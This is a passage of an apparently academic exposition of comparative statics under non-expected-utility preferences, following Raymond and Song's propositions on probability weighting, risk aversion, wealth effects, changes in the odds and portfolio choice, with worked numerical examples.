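Suppose a salesperson gets a share θ of a possible $1,000 sale, and effort raises the chance of the sale from 0.2 to 0.5. Let u\*(z) = z and ω(p) = 2p − p². A chance q of the commission is then worth q² times the commission, so effort adds 1,000θ(0.25 − 0.04) = 210θ. If effort is as unpleasant as losing $30, the salesperson exerts it at a 20% commission, where it adds $42, but not at 10%, where it adds $21. Probability weighting reduces the value of effort from 300θ to 210θ, but a higher commission still makes effort more worthwhile.

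With a curved u\*, the slope of v in s is proportional to θu\*1(θs). This rises with θ only if relative risk aversion is at most 1. A more risk-averse salesperson may work less at a higher commission, because extra money matters less to someone already well paid.

The proposition does not cover the portfolio problem. A larger risky position makes both large losses and large gains more likely, so it is not first-order dominant.

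### What each set of conditions costs

The table compares the conditions for a single peak (Propositions 6.1 and 6.2) with the two that allow several.

| | Propositions 6.1 and 6.2 | Proposition 6.3 | Proposition 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of V | Hadamard | Gateaux | Gateaux |
| Shape of U in x | Quasiconcave | No restriction | No restriction |
| Condition on local utility | v, v1 or −v11 is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ) | The same function is nonnegative and log-supermodular in (s,θ,α) or (s,θ,−α) | v is supermodular in (s,θ) |
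| Lotteries at which it must hold | Those that some action produces | Mixtures of any two of those | Mixtures of any two of those |
| Condition on the odds | The matching single-crossing test, and the odds are differentiable in x | The matching single-crossing test | First-order dominance |
| Property of U | Interval dominance | Single crossing in two variables | Supermodular |
| Where the best action rises | On every interval | On every menu | On every menu, also after subtracting a cost |

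Neither Proposition 6.1 nor Proposition 6.3 is a special case of the other. Raymond and Song regard 6.3 as the more natural extension of the expected-utility theory, but they consider 6.1 far more useful because most familiar models are Hadamard differentiable and 6.1's condition on local utility is easier to check. The exclusion of probability weighting strengthens their case.

### Changing V without changing preferences

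Replacing V by a smooth increasing function g(V) leaves preferences unchanged, but it multiplies the local utility function at F by g′(V(F)) and may add a constant that depends on F. The ratio −u11/u1 does not change. Whether a condition on local utility still holds depends on whether the values it compares are multiplied by the same factor.

| Condition | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
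| v1 or −v11 log-supermodular in (s,θ) at each x | Yes | At given x and θ, the factor is the same in every state and cancels |
| v log-supermodular | Not always | An added constant changes the ratios, even under expected utility |
| v1 or −v11 log-supermodular in (s,θ,α) | Not always | The factor can vary with θ and α together |
| v supermodular in (s,θ) | Not always | The factor can vary with θ |

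Raymond and Song state that the last two conditions survive when θ changes preferences and not payoffs. For the third row, they agree that the conditions can fail when θ changes payoffs. The first claim needs a qualification, because V may vary with θ, and then so does g′(V). For example, let V be the mean of s plus θ. The slope of v in s is 1 for every θ, so v is supermodular. For log V, the slope is 1/(mean + θ), which falls as θ rises, so the condition fails although no preference has changed.

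The joint condition can fail in the same way, even for people who maximise expected utility. Suppose that u\*1 is log-supermodular and that the gain from the higher action is −1, 2 and 1 at three rising values of θ. V satisfies the joint condition because v1 does not vary with α. Replacing V by e^V multiplies v1 by a factor whose logarithm changes along the path at the rates −1, 2 and 1. The requirement on parameter and path would hold only if these rates rose throughout or fell throughout, but they rise and then fall.

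Kartik and colleagues note that increasing transformations of V preserve single crossing, even when the transformation differs for each θ. It is therefore enough to find one version of V that passes the test, and a failure with another version does not show that choices move the wrong way.

An increasing transformation of V can destroy supermodularity, which matters once there is a cost to subtract. Let V be the mean plus θ, and suppose that effort raises the mean from 10 to 20. If the person maximises V minus a cost, effort is worth 10 whatever θ is. If the person maximises log V minus a cost of 0.5, effort is worth 0.69 at θ = 0 and 0.41 at θ = 10, so the person makes the effort at θ = 0 but not at θ = 10. V and log V imply different trade-offs between lotteries and effort, but we cannot tell which one to use from choices among lotteries alone, because both rank the lotteries identically.

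## Portfolio choice when risk attitude or wealth changes

When an investor divides wealth between two assets, a larger risky position has no separate cost to subtract from V, so any V that ranks lotteries correctly gives the right answer. Raymond and Song apply Proposition 6.1, the version that assumes a single peak, to two cases, one where the investor becomes more tolerant of risk and one where the investor becomes richer. Their condition for risk tolerance has been known since 1982, but they need a new one for wealth.

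### More and less risk-averse investors

Machina extended Pratt's comparison of two people to smooth preferences. If A and B both have Fréchet differentiable preferences, these two statements are equivalent:

- At every lottery F and every outcome z, −u11(z,F)/u1(z,F) is at least as high for A as for B.
- Whenever a gamble forms part of a larger lottery, the sure amount that A finds as good in its place is no higher than the amount that B finds as good.

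Suppose also that both people are what Machina calls diversifiers, meaning that their objectives have a single peak in the amount invested. Then another equivalent condition is that A never invests more in a risky asset than B does, even when the investment is only one part of the lottery.

The larger lottery matters because, without independence, the value of a gamble depends on the other outcomes in the lottery that contains it. With the weighting function ω(p) = 2p − p² and u\*(z) = z, a coin flip between nothing and $100 is worth $25 on its own. If a person has only a 50% chance of facing the flip and otherwise gets $100, replacing the flip with a sure $41.67 would leave them equally well off. Comparing two people who each hold a single gamble would miss such differences.

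To see why a higher ratio makes A more cautious, we can start with a sure amount that B finds as good as some gamble. We stretch it gradually into the gamble, adding or subtracting a constant at each step so that B stays indifferent. Each small step lowers the bad outcomes and raises the good ones, and the losses and gains cancel under B's local utility function. A's marginal utility at the bad outcomes, relative to the good ones, is higher than B's, so no step makes A better off. A therefore likes the gamble no more than the sure amount.

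By Proposition 7.1 of Raymond and Song, the best investment in the risky asset rises with risk tolerance θ if V is Hadamard differentiable, U is quasiconcave in x, and u1(z,θ,F) is log-supermodular in (z,θ) at every F. The last condition means that −u11/u1 falls as θ rises. The result follows directly from Proposition 6.1, because the distributions of final wealth for two positions cross only once, where the risky asset earns the safe return.

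This is the investment half of Machina's theorem under weaker smoothness. The gain is real, because rank-dependent preferences are Hadamard but not Fréchet differentiable.

### Probability weighting as distorted odds

Chew, Karni and Safra (1987), in *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities*, had already worked out what greater risk aversion means for rank-dependent utility. Raymond and Song obtain their portfolio result as a corollary. The slope of the local utility function is

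u1(z,θ,F) = ω1(F(z),θ)·u\*1(z,θ),

so it is enough that ω1 and u\*1 are both log-supermodular. In other words, the more cautious person has both a more concave utility function and a more concave weighting function.

Portfolio choice is unusually simple for these investors. While x is positive, a higher return always means higher final wealth. The probability of ending with wr + x(s − r) or less is therefore Fs(s), the probability of a return of s or less, whatever x and w are. The value of the position is

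U(x,w) = ∫ u\*(wr + x(s − r)) dω(Fs(s)).

This is the expected utility of someone who believes the return has the distribution ω(Fs(s)). If ω is concave, the believed odds are worse than the true ones. The believed odds don't depend on wealth or the size of the position, so among positive positions the investor behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with those beliefs.

If u\* is concave, U is concave in x over this range, so we need not assume that it has a single peak. The reversal between the two rank-dependent people in the earlier sections therefore cannot occur here, because their objectives had two peaks. In the portfolio problem, a more concave ω shifts the believed odds towards low returns and moves the peak to a lower x.

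For an example, let ω(p) = p + κp(1 − p), with κ between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 there is no weighting, and κ = 1 gives the function 2p − p². Let r = 1 and let s be 0.5 or 2 with equal chance. The bad return then gets a weight of ω(½) = ½ + κ/4, and an investor with log utility maximises

(½ − κ/4) ln(w + x) + (½ + κ/4) ln(w − x/2).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(½ − 3κ/4).

The investor puts half of wealth into the asset at κ = 0. At κ = 0.4, the bad return has a weight of 0.6 and the share is 20%. The share reaches zero at κ = 2/3 and stays there for any higher κ. The table also includes an investor whose utility function is −1/z, which is more concave than the logarithm.

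| Share of wealth in the risky asset | κ = 0 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u\* = ln z | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| u\* = −1/z | 24% | 17% | 10% |

The share falls along every row and down every column, as the corollary implies. The corollary does not rank the shares of two people when one has the more concave u\* and the other the more concave ω. In the table, the −1/z investor without weighting holds 24% and the log investor with κ = 0.4 holds 20%. If the good return is 3 instead of 2, the −1/z investor holds 33% and the log investor holds 50%. Neither investor is more risk averse in Machina's sense, and which of them holds more depends on the asset.

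As long as the position stays positive, the 20% share alone cannot show whether the investor is weighting probabilities or believes that the bad return has a 60% chance. Choices like Allais's can distinguish the two, because they depend on the ranks of the outcomes in a way that no fixed belief reproduces.

As under expected utility, the best x rises with wealth whenever −u\*11/u\*1 falls with z, because wealth does not alter the distorted odds. In the example, the share invested depends on κ but not on w, so the amount invested grows in proportion to wealth. Chew and colleagues proved the general version, and Raymond and Song again recover it as a corollary.

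### When wealth changes both the outcome and the lottery

For other preferences, the effect of wealth requires a condition that moves z and F together. Let t̃ be any random gain or loss, let t be any fixed amount, and let Fy be the distribution of y + t̃. A differentiable V has differentiable decreasing absolute risk aversion, or D-DARA, if

−u11(y + t, Fy)/u1(y + t, Fy)

falls or stays the same as y rises, for every t and every t̃. An increase in y adds the same amount to the outcome at which we measure risk aversion and to every outcome of the lottery.

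The optimal investment rises with wealth if V is Hadamard differentiable and has D-DARA, and U is quasiconcave in x (Raymond and Song, Proposition 7.2). D-DARA is the same as log-supermodularity of u1(y + t, Fy) in (t,y), the condition Proposition 6.1 requires when y is the value of initial wealth in the safe asset. Under expected utility, F does not affect the ratio, and D-DARA becomes ordinary decreasing absolute risk aversion.

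D-DARA can also be read as a comparison between two people. A person with initial wealth y has preferences over gains and losses, and the same person with more wealth can be treated as someone else. The local utility of a gain t for the poorer person is u(y + t, Fy). D-DARA is therefore the requirement that the richer person is less risk averse than the poorer one in Machina's sense, and Proposition 7.2 becomes a case of Proposition 7.1. Raymond and Song note that some problems can be set up either way and that the resulting conditions are the same.

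D-DARA allows the two effects to have opposite signs. The ratio may rise with z at a fixed lottery if improvements in the lottery lower it by enough. The mean–variance investor is on the boundary of this case. The ratio may also fall with z and rise as the lottery improves, so long as the fall is larger. Machina's hypotheses have this second pair of signs, with −u11/u1 falling in z under Hypothesis I and rising as F improves under Hypothesis II.

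Insurance is the same problem in other terms. Suppose full cover for a house costs P, the random loss is L, and the owner leaves a fraction x uninsured. Final wealth is

w − (1 − x)P − xL = (w − P) + x(P − L),

so the uninsured fraction plays the part of the risky investment, with P − L in place of s − r. Under the matching conditions, a more risk-averse owner buys more cover, and an owner who becomes richer but keeps the same house buys less. Machina (1995), in *Non-Expected Utility and The Robustness of the Classical Insurance Paradigm*, examined a wide range of insurance problems, from deductibles to risk-sharing agreements, and found that most, though not all, of the basic results survive without expected utility.

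### When initial wealth is itself random

D-DARA concerns an investor who knows their initial wealth. Even under expected utility, decreasing absolute risk aversion is not enough when initial wealth is random and the new risk is related to it. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argued that the Arrow–Pratt measure is generally too weak for comparing risky situations and proposed a stronger ordering.

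A person with log utility has an equal chance of ending up with wealth of $10 or $100. At $100, a coin flip then adds or removes $10. The person would agree in advance to pay about 4.6 cents at either wealth level to remove the flip. If both wealth levels are $10 higher, the flip occurs at $110 and reduces expected utility slightly less, yet the person would pay about 7 cents to remove it. This is because the payment reduces utility most when wealth is low, and the extra $10 makes that reduction much smaller.

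The premium depends on curvature at one level of wealth and marginal utility at others, so Ross's ordering compares the two across levels. A is more risk averse than B in Ross's sense if −u\*11(z)/u\*1(y) is at least as high for A at every pair of wealth levels z and y, not only where z = y. Machina and Neilson (1987), in *The Ross Characterization of Risk Aversion*, strengthened Ross's result and extended it to smooth preferences without the independence axiom. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, in the *American Economic Review*, shows that the classical comparison corresponds to the propensity to buy full insurance, and Ross's to the propensity to buy partial insurance.

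Machina used the idea for wealth effects in a second paper of 1982, *A Stronger Characterization of Declining Risk Aversion*. His generalised condition requires that

−u11(z,F) / ∫ u1(t,F) dF(t)

falls both as z rises and as F improves. The ratio has a direct meaning. Suppose a small risk with variance σ² arises only if wealth is z, which has probability p. The person would pay about ½pσ² times this ratio, in every state, to avoid it.

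No expected-utility maximiser with a strictly concave u\* can satisfy Machina's condition. When F improves, the numerator is unchanged at each z while average marginal utility falls, so the ratio rises. Log utility has D-DARA but fails Machina's condition, as the rise in the premium from 4.6 to 7 cents illustrates. Raymond and Song note that neither condition implies the other, although Machina showed that his can also be used to derive the rise in investment when initial wealth is certain. For that simpler question, D-DARA is closer to the textbook condition.

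### A quadratic investor who buys less when richer

The quadratic preferences V(F) = ∫ R dF + ½[∫ S dF]² show how D-DARA can fail although risk aversion falls with z at every fixed lottery. Raymond and Song choose

R(z) = (1 − e^(−αz))/α and S(z) = (1 − e^(−βz))/β,

with α and β positive and no outcome below zero. Each function alone would be the utility of a person with constant absolute risk aversion, α for R and β for S. Write m for the expected value of S under F. The slope of the local utility function is

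u1(z,F) = e^(−αz) + m·e^(−βz),

and local risk aversion is a weighted average of α and β:

−u11/u1 = (α + ρβ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ = m·e^((α−β)z).

When F is fixed, m is constant. If α exceeds β, ρ rises with z and the average moves towards β. If β exceeds α, ρ falls with z and the average moves towards α. In both cases the average moves towards the lower value, so local risk aversion falls with z. If α and β are equal, local risk aversion is constant.

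Greater wealth also raises m, because S is increasing. If α ≥ β, this moves the average towards β, in the same direction as the effect of z, and D-DARA holds. If β is larger, the rise in m moves the average towards the higher risk aversion, against the effect of z. When outcomes are near zero, m is small and each extra dollar raises it by a large proportion, so its effect outweighs that of z. D-DARA therefore holds only if α ≥ β.

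Now let α = 0.42 and β = 0.57, with the asset that pays 0.5 or 2 and r = 1. (Wealth can be in units of $100,000.) The investor ends with w + x or w − x/2. A good return adds twice as much per unit invested as a bad return takes away, so the first-order condition is

u1(w + x, F) = ½u1(w − x/2, F),

where F is the lottery produced by the best x itself. The table checks the solution at two levels of wealth.

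| w | Best x | Final wealth if good, bad | m | u1 if good | ½u1 if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.86 | 0.944 | 2.804, 1.388 | 1.179 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| 2.49 | 0.941 | 3.431, 2.019 | 1.353 | 0.428 | 0.428 |

Investment falls. U is concave in x at both levels of wealth, so the single-peak assumption holds and the failure comes from D-DARA alone.

We can separate the two effects by taking the local utility function at the best lottery for w = 1.86 and keeping it fixed, as it would be for an expected-utility maximiser.

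| | w = 1.86 | w = 2.49, local utility unchanged | w = 2.49, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local risk aversion after a good return | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.487 |
| Local risk aversion after a bad return | 0.493 | 0.490 | 0.495 |
| Best x | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.941 |

If m stayed at 1.179, extra wealth would lower risk aversion at both outcomes and raise x by 0.007. But m rises to 1.353, which more than offsets that increase, so x falls.

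Swapping α and β gives an investor with D-DARA. This investor's best x increases from 0.978 to 0.996 over the same rise in wealth. A wider range of wealth shows how the two investors differ.

| w | Best x, α = 0.42 and β = 0.57 | Best x, α = 0.57 and β = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.939 |
| 1.86 | 0.944 | 0.978 |
| 2.49 | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.954 | 1.035 |
| 10 | 1.002 | 1.068 |

Someone with constant absolute risk aversion a would put ln 2/(1.5a) into this asset, which is 1.100 for a = 0.42 and 0.811 for a = 0.57. Both investors put in amounts between these two values and approach 1.100 as they grow rich. The one without D-DARA first invests less as wealth rises, until wealth reaches about 2.65. Beyond that point m can increase only slightly, so the effect of z dominates and investment rises. Investment can therefore rise over a particular range of wealth without D-DARA, but D-DARA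 ensures that it does not fall at any level of wealth.

The fall in investment is small, about a third of one per cent when wealth rises by a third. More importantly, it occurs for the investor with β above α, who satisfies both of Machina's hypotheses: risk aversion falls with z, and it rises as F improves, because a better lottery has a higher m. The investor with α above β violates Hypothesis II. So in this family, the preferences that fit the Allais-type evidence are the ones under which a richer person may invest less.

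### Preferences on which wealth has no effect

Under expected utility, only constant absolute risk aversion makes the best investment independent of wealth for every asset. Without independence there are many more such preferences. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, characterise every way of assigning a number to a lottery that respects first-order dominance and is additive, meaning that the number for the sum of two independent gambles is the sum of their numbers. All of them have the form

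V(F) = ∫ (1/a) ln E_F[e^(az)] dμ(a),

where μ is a set of weights that add up to one. For negative a, the expression inside the integral is the certainty equivalent of a person with constant absolute risk aversion −a. Positive values of a belong to risk lovers, and a = 0 gives the mean. V is thus a weighted average of certainty equivalents. (The mean–variance functional is additive too, but it can rank a dominated lottery higher.)

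Under additivity, the best x does not depend on initial wealth. Initial wealth is a sure amount and so is independent of any risk, which means U(x,w) equals wr plus the value of the gain or loss x(s − r) taken alone. Changing w therefore shifts U(x,w) by the same amount for every x. The result does not require U to be single-peaked or smooth in x.

Suppose V is the equally weighted average of the certainty equivalents of two people whose absolute risk aversion is 1/100 and 1/50. With the asset that pays 0.5 or 2, they would invest $46.20 and $23.10. An investor who maximises V invests about $31.20 at every level of wealth. An expected-utility maximiser would need a constant risk aversion of about 0.0148 to choose the same amount, but the V-maximiser's risk aversion for very small risks is 0.015, so no single utility function matches both this investment and the investor's attitude to very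 small risks.

The local utility function gives the same answer. Raymond and Song derive it as

u(z,F) = ∫ (1/a) e^(az)/E_F[e^(az)] dμ(a).

Adding y to z and to every outcome of F multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^(ay), so the factor cancels. Local risk aversion at each gain or loss is therefore the same at every level of wealth, and D-DARA holds with equality. An independent salary, however risky, does not change the investment either, because additivity separates the salary's value from the portfolio's in the same way.

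## Choice when the odds themselves change

An investor may buy more of a risky asset because its prospects have improved, even though her wealth and preferences have not changed. Here the parameter θ changes the odds and the action x changes the payoffs, the reverse of the earlier sections. Let g(s;θ) be the density of the state s, G(s;θ) its cumulative distribution, and φ(s,x) the payoff in state s. In the portfolio example, s is the risky asset's return and φ(s,x) = wr + x(s − r).

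Under expected utility, this reversal makes little difference. The gain from a higher action is

U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ) = ∫ [u\*(φ(s,x̂)) − u\*(φ(s,x))] g(s;θ) ds.

The bracket does not depend on θ and the density does not depend on the action, so the aggregation lemma applies with the roles of utility and odds exchanged. For anyone who prefers more money, whether or not they are risk averse, a larger position lowers utility when s is below r and raises it when s is above r. The best investment therefore rises with θ if g is log-supermodular, which means that g(s;θ̂)/g(s;θ) rises with s whenever θ̂ > θ. Economists call this a likelihood-ratio improvement.

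First-order dominance alone would not guarantee that the investor buys more of the asset. Suppose the asset pays 0.5 or 3 per dollar with equal chance, r is 1, and her utility function is −1/z. She then puts 33% of her wealth into the asset. If the good return rises from 3 to 10, she puts in only 29%, because a smaller position now makes her rich in the good state and she would rather limit her loss in the bad one. Schlee, in *The Preservation of Comparative Statics under Uncertainty*, lists other surprises that arise under expected utility, including that a higher return on a safe asset can reduce demand for it when other assets are risky. Ormiston and Schlee (1992), in *Necessary conditions for comparative statics under uncertainty*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for several kinds of dominance to move choices in one direction. Their conditions show that a theorem must assume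 more about preferences to cover more changes in the odds.

### The odds enter twice

Without independence, the slope of the objective is

U1(x,θ) = ∫ u1(φ(s,x),F(·;x,θ)) φ2(s,x) g(s;θ) ds,

where F(·;x,θ) is the lottery over money and φ2 is the extra payoff from a slightly higher action. The parameter now appears in the density and also in the lottery at which we take the local utility function. Better odds make good states more likely, and they also change how much the person values money in every state.

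William Neilson separated these effects in *Comparative statics derivatives with nonlinear preferences*, published in 1995. For the problem here, we can write the split as

U12(x,θ) = ∫ u1 φ2 g2 ds + ∫ (∂u1/∂θ) φ2 g ds,

where g2 is the derivative of the density in θ. The first integral is the linear effect, in which the odds change and the local utility function stays fixed. The second is the nonlinear effect, in which the local utility function changes because the lottery does.

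For the mean–variance investor, both effects are positive. Let b = 0.005, r = 1 and w = 100, and let the asset pay 1.5 or 0.7 per dollar. At even odds, the best x is 62.5. If the chance of the good return rises to 0.6, an investor who kept her old local utility function would choose 102.8. The mean–variance investor chooses 117.2, because the better odds also raise her mean final wealth, which makes her local utility function less risk-averse at every wealth level.

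Raymond and Song report that, according to Neilson, the nonlinear terms disappear for some restrictive classes of preferences, such as betweenness preferences. In weighted utility, for example, the local utility function depends on the lottery only through V(F), apart from a positive factor that is the same for every outcome. A small change in x around the best action leaves V unchanged, so it does not alter the local trade-offs.

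### Functional separation

Some expected-utility results carry over without any condition on how local utility responds to the action's effect on the lottery. Machina's *Comparative statics and non-expected utility preferences* (1989) describes what separates results that carry over from those that do not, and proves that an important family of theorems does. In that family, the action changes neither the odds nor the money paid. It changes only how much the person cares about each state. The objective is

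U(x,θ) = V(x,G(·;θ)),

with local utility u(s,x,G). Machina called this "functional separation of the probability distribution from the control variable".

Local utility functions describe the effect of changing a lottery. Here the action leaves the lottery alone, so they cannot give us U(x̂,θ) − U(x,θ). But they can give us the effect of better odds at a fixed action:

U(x,θ̂) − U(x,θ) = ∫₀¹ [∫ u(s,x,Gα) d(G(s;θ̂) − G(s;θ))] dα,

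where Gα = (1 − α)G(·;θ) + αG(·;θ̂). Suppose that θ̂ gives a first-order dominant distribution of states and that u(s,x,Gα) is supermodular in (s,x) at every α. A higher action then makes better states more valuable, and the improvement in the odds adds more to U at x̂ than at x. This is supermodularity of U, which treats x and θ symmetrically, so the best action rises with θ. Single crossing lacks this symmetry, and we cannot derive it by the same detour.

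A gardener decides how much to plant before knowing whether the season will be wet. Planting x gives her a payoff of x − x²/2 in a wet season and −x²/2 in a dry one. If the chance of a wet season is q, she plants x = q under expected utility. If she instead applies the weighting function ω(p) = 2p − p² to the probability of a dry season, the wet season gets the remaining weight, 1 − ω(1 − q) = q², and she plants x = q². When q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, her planting rises from 0.50 to 0.70 under expected utility and from 0.25 to 0.49 with the weighting.

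Machina assumed Fréchet differentiability, which probability weighting violates. Chew and Nishimura extended the analysis to Gateaux differentiable preferences, which include the second gardener's.

Proposition A4 of Raymond and Song reproduces the first part of Machina's theorem and also covers actions that change payoffs. In that case, the local utility of state s is u(φ(s,x),F), where F is the lottery that x produces at the mixed odds Gα. This local utility must be supermodular in (s,x), with x now affecting both the payoff φ(s,x) and the lottery F.

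For an investor who maximises expected utility, this condition becomes

x(s − r) · [−u\*11(z)/u\*1(z)] ≤ 1, with z = wr + x(s − r).

Log utility always satisfies this condition, since the left side is then the gain on the risky position as a share of final wealth. The utility function −1/z fails it when gains are large, as in the example where the good return rose from 3 to 10. For rank-dependent utility, the proposition gives the same condition on u\* and none on ω. The local value of a slightly better return is ω1(Gα(s)) · x · u\*1(z), and the first factor, which comes from the weighting function, does not vary with x as long as x is positive. So a log investor buys more after any first-order improvement in returns, however she weights probabilities.

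### When better returns raise investment

For investors who do not satisfy A4's condition, the other route is to require more of the change in the odds. Proposition A1 of Raymond and Song states that U1(x,θ) is single crossing in θ under four assumptions:

1. V is Hadamard differentiable.
2. g(s;θ) is log-supermodular, so a higher θ is a likelihood-ratio improvement.
3. Local utility strictly increases in money, φ(s,x) increases in s and is differentiable in x, and the extra payoff from a higher action is single crossing in s.
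4. u1(z,F) is log-supermodular in (z,F), meaning that −u11(z,F)/u1(z,F) falls or stays the same at every z as F improves in the sense of first-order dominance.

The proof holds x fixed. A likelihood-ratio improvement in the distribution of states is also a first-order improvement, and since better states pay more, the lottery over money improves too. By the fourth assumption, u1(φ(s,x),F(·;x,θ)) is then log-supermodular in (s,θ). The density is also log-supermodular, so the product of the two is as well. The remaining factor, φ2(s,x), is single crossing in s and does not depend on θ, so the aggregation lemma applies.

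Proposition A5 is the portfolio version. The expected return must exceed r at every θ, which ensures that the investor holds some of the asset and gains from higher returns. If U also has a single peak in x, the best investment rises with θ. Raymond and Song suggest interpreting θ as a signal, such as an analyst's forecast, that makes higher returns relatively more likely.

The fourth assumption differs from D-DARA, the condition for an increase in wealth, because D-DARA lets the effects of z and F on risk aversion offset each other. When only the odds change, a position of a given size still pays the same amount in each state, so only F changes. A5 requires that an improvement in F never increase local risk aversion.

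This is the opposite of Machina's Hypothesis II, under which people with better lotteries are more averse to a given risk. The two are compatible only if local risk aversion does not depend on the lottery, as under expected utility. A5 therefore excludes the preferences Machina used to explain Allais-type choices. It covers the quadratic preferences of the previous section when α ≥ β, which is also when they satisfy D-DARA. Better odds may still raise investment for people who satisfy Hypothesis II, because the proof only requires the product of u1 and the density g to be log-supermodular, so g can compensate when u1 is not log-supermodular.

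The mean–variance investor satisfies the fourth assumption only while her local utility increases in money. Suppose the asset returns 0.9 or 1.2 with equal chance, and again let b = 0.005 and r = 1. She invests $222. Now add a 1% chance of a return of 3 and reduce the other two probabilities in proportion. She cuts her investment to $116, even though this change is a likelihood-ratio improvement. At that investment, a return of 3 leaves her final wealth $224 above its mean. Her local utility decreases beyond 1/(2b) = $100 above the mean, so she would pay to make that outcome smaller. The example is a stronger objection to mean–variance preferences than to the proposition.

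The other results in this group don't require a single peak and need only Gateaux differentiability. Proposition A2 requires local utility itself to be log-supermodular in the state, the action, the parameter and the position α on the path between two actions' lotteries. As before, adding a constant can violate this condition. Proposition A3 keeps the assumptions on g and φ from A1 and gives two alternative conditions on local utility.

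Under one alternative, u(φ(s,x),F) is supermodular in (x,F) at every state. Raymond and Song call this very restrictive. If the higher action loses money in some states and gains money in others, an improvement in F must not raise the local value of the money lost or lower that of the money gained. Together, these requirements make differences in local utility the same at every F. The other alternative requires u1(z,F) to be log-supermodular in z, α and θ together when F is the mixture at α. Raymond and Song express this as −u11/u1 falling in both α and θ. Log-supermodularity in three variables also reimposes the requirement on parameter and path from Proposition 6.3.

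### A shift that separates two kinds of investor

A change in the odds can lead people with the same taste for money to adjust their choices in opposite directions. In *Comparative statics tests between decision models under risk*, Michael Ormiston and Edward Schlee identify a change in an asset's returns that leads every risk-averse expected-utility investor to buy more of the asset but some risk-averse investors with rank-dependent utility to buy less.

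A change of this kind is easy to construct. Start with an asset that pays 0.5 or 2 with equal chance, and let r be 1. Then let the asset pay exactly 1 half of the time, 0.5 with probability 0.24 and 2 with probability 0.26. When the return is 1, the size of the position makes no difference. For any two positions, write D for the gain in utility from the larger one when the return is 2, and L for the loss when it is 0.5. The advantage of the larger position changes from

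0.5D − 0.5L to 0.26D − 0.24L = 0.48(0.5D − 0.5L) + 0.02D.

If it was positive or zero before, it is positive now, so every expected-utility investor buys at least as much. The example for rank-dependent utility uses log utility and the weighting function ω(p) = p + 0.4p(1 − p).

| | Even chance of 0.5 or 2 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the loss per unit of probability | 1.20 | 1.30 |
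| Weight on the gain per unit of probability | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Share invested with this weighting | 20% | 11% |
| Share invested without weighting | 50% | 56% |

The return of 1 pushes the loss further into the lower tail, where ω is steep, and the gain further into the upper tail, where ω is flat. The true odds of a gain against a loss improve slightly, but the weighted odds get worse.

The expected-utility half of the example uses only a preference for more money, and both investors rank sure amounts of money identically. The example therefore also bears on whether an expected-utility prediction that depends only on how a person ranks sure outcomes holds for someone with the same ranking but without independence. Schlee asks this question in *The preservation of multivariate comparative statics in nonexpected utility theory* (1994) and finds that the effects of greater risk aversion carry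 over under an axiom called Almost Degenerate Independence, but the effects of changes in outside risks do not, even under stringent assumptions.

Quiggin's positive results for rank-dependent utility are compatible with this, because they rest on the separation between probabilities and utilities that the model retains. One case where the separation helps is a change that moves the returns but keeps their order. Suppose each return s becomes τ(s,θ), where τ increases in s. The investor's objective is

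U(x,θ) = ∫ u\*(wr + x(τ(s,θ) − r)) dω(G(s)),

where G is the original distribution of returns. The weights ω(G(s)) do not move with θ, so any expected-utility theorem that holds for every fixed belief also holds here. For instance, adding the same amount to every return raises investment under decreasing absolute risk aversion. If the even chance of 0.5 or 2 becomes an even chance of 0.6 or 2.1, the log investor without weighting goes from 50% to 80%, and the one with weighting from 20% to 45%. In the reversal above, by contrast, the original return of 0.5 sometimes stays at 0.5 and sometimes becomes 1, so no function τ can describe the change.

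Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004), in *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk, risk attitudes*, study one of Quiggin's measures of risk suited to ranked outcomes, the monotone mean-preserving increase in risk. Such an increase leaves the mean unchanged, while the gap between any two percentiles of the distribution widens or stays the same.

### Two deductions about probability weighting

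Raymond and Song do not apply Proposition A5 to rank-dependent utility. If we do, we can deduce that the proposition's condition excludes all probability weighting, but that its conclusion still holds for a family of weighting functions.

To deduce the exclusion, take the condition as stated, for every pair of lotteries ordered by first-order dominance. With u1(z,F) = ω1(F(z))·u\*1(z), it requires

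ω1(F̂(z))/ω1(F(z))

never to fall as z rises, whenever F̂ dominates F. Choose two lotteries that differ only for outcomes in the middle. The ratio is 1 below the middle and 1 above it, so it must be 1 in between. We can choose the lotteries so that their cumulative probabilities in the middle are any two numbers between 0 and 1. Therefore ω1 is constant and ω is linear. With ω(p) = 2p − p², for example, let the cumulative probabilities at three outcomes be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 under F and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 under F̂. The ratio goes 1, 1.5, 1.

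The positive deduction concerns ω(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^γ, with γ ≥ 1. If γ is a whole number, an investor with this function treats the return as the worst of γ independent draws, and γ = 2 gives 2p − p². As the previous section explained, she behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with distorted odds, which here have the density

γ(1 − G(s;θ))^(γ−1) · g(s;θ).

When θ rises to θ̂, this density changes by a factor proportional to

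[(1 − G(s;θ̂))/(1 − G(s;θ))]^(γ−1) · g(s;θ̂)/g(s;θ).

A likelihood-ratio improvement means that the last ratio rises with s. The ratio in square brackets is an average of the same likelihood ratio over all returns above s. As s rises, the lowest values drop out of this average, so it rises too. The distorted odds therefore also undergo a likelihood-ratio improvement, and the expected-utility result applies to them. Investment rises for every increasing u\*, without any assumption about peaks, provided the investor cannot take short positions.

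The log investor with γ = 2 invests more in the asset that pays 0.5 or 2 when the good return becomes more likely. At a 60% chance of the good return, she gives it a weight of 0.36 and invests 8% of her wealth. At 65%, the weight is 0.4225 and she invests 27%. She does this even though she violates A5's condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It must hold for every dominance-ordered pair of lotteries, but A5's proof uses it only at the lotteries that the changing odds produce, where she satisfies it.

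But the conclusion does not hold for every concave ω. Let ω have slope 1.9 up to p = 0.1 and slope 0.9 above it, let u\*(z) = −e^(−z/100), and let an asset pay 0, 2 or 21 per dollar, with r = 1.

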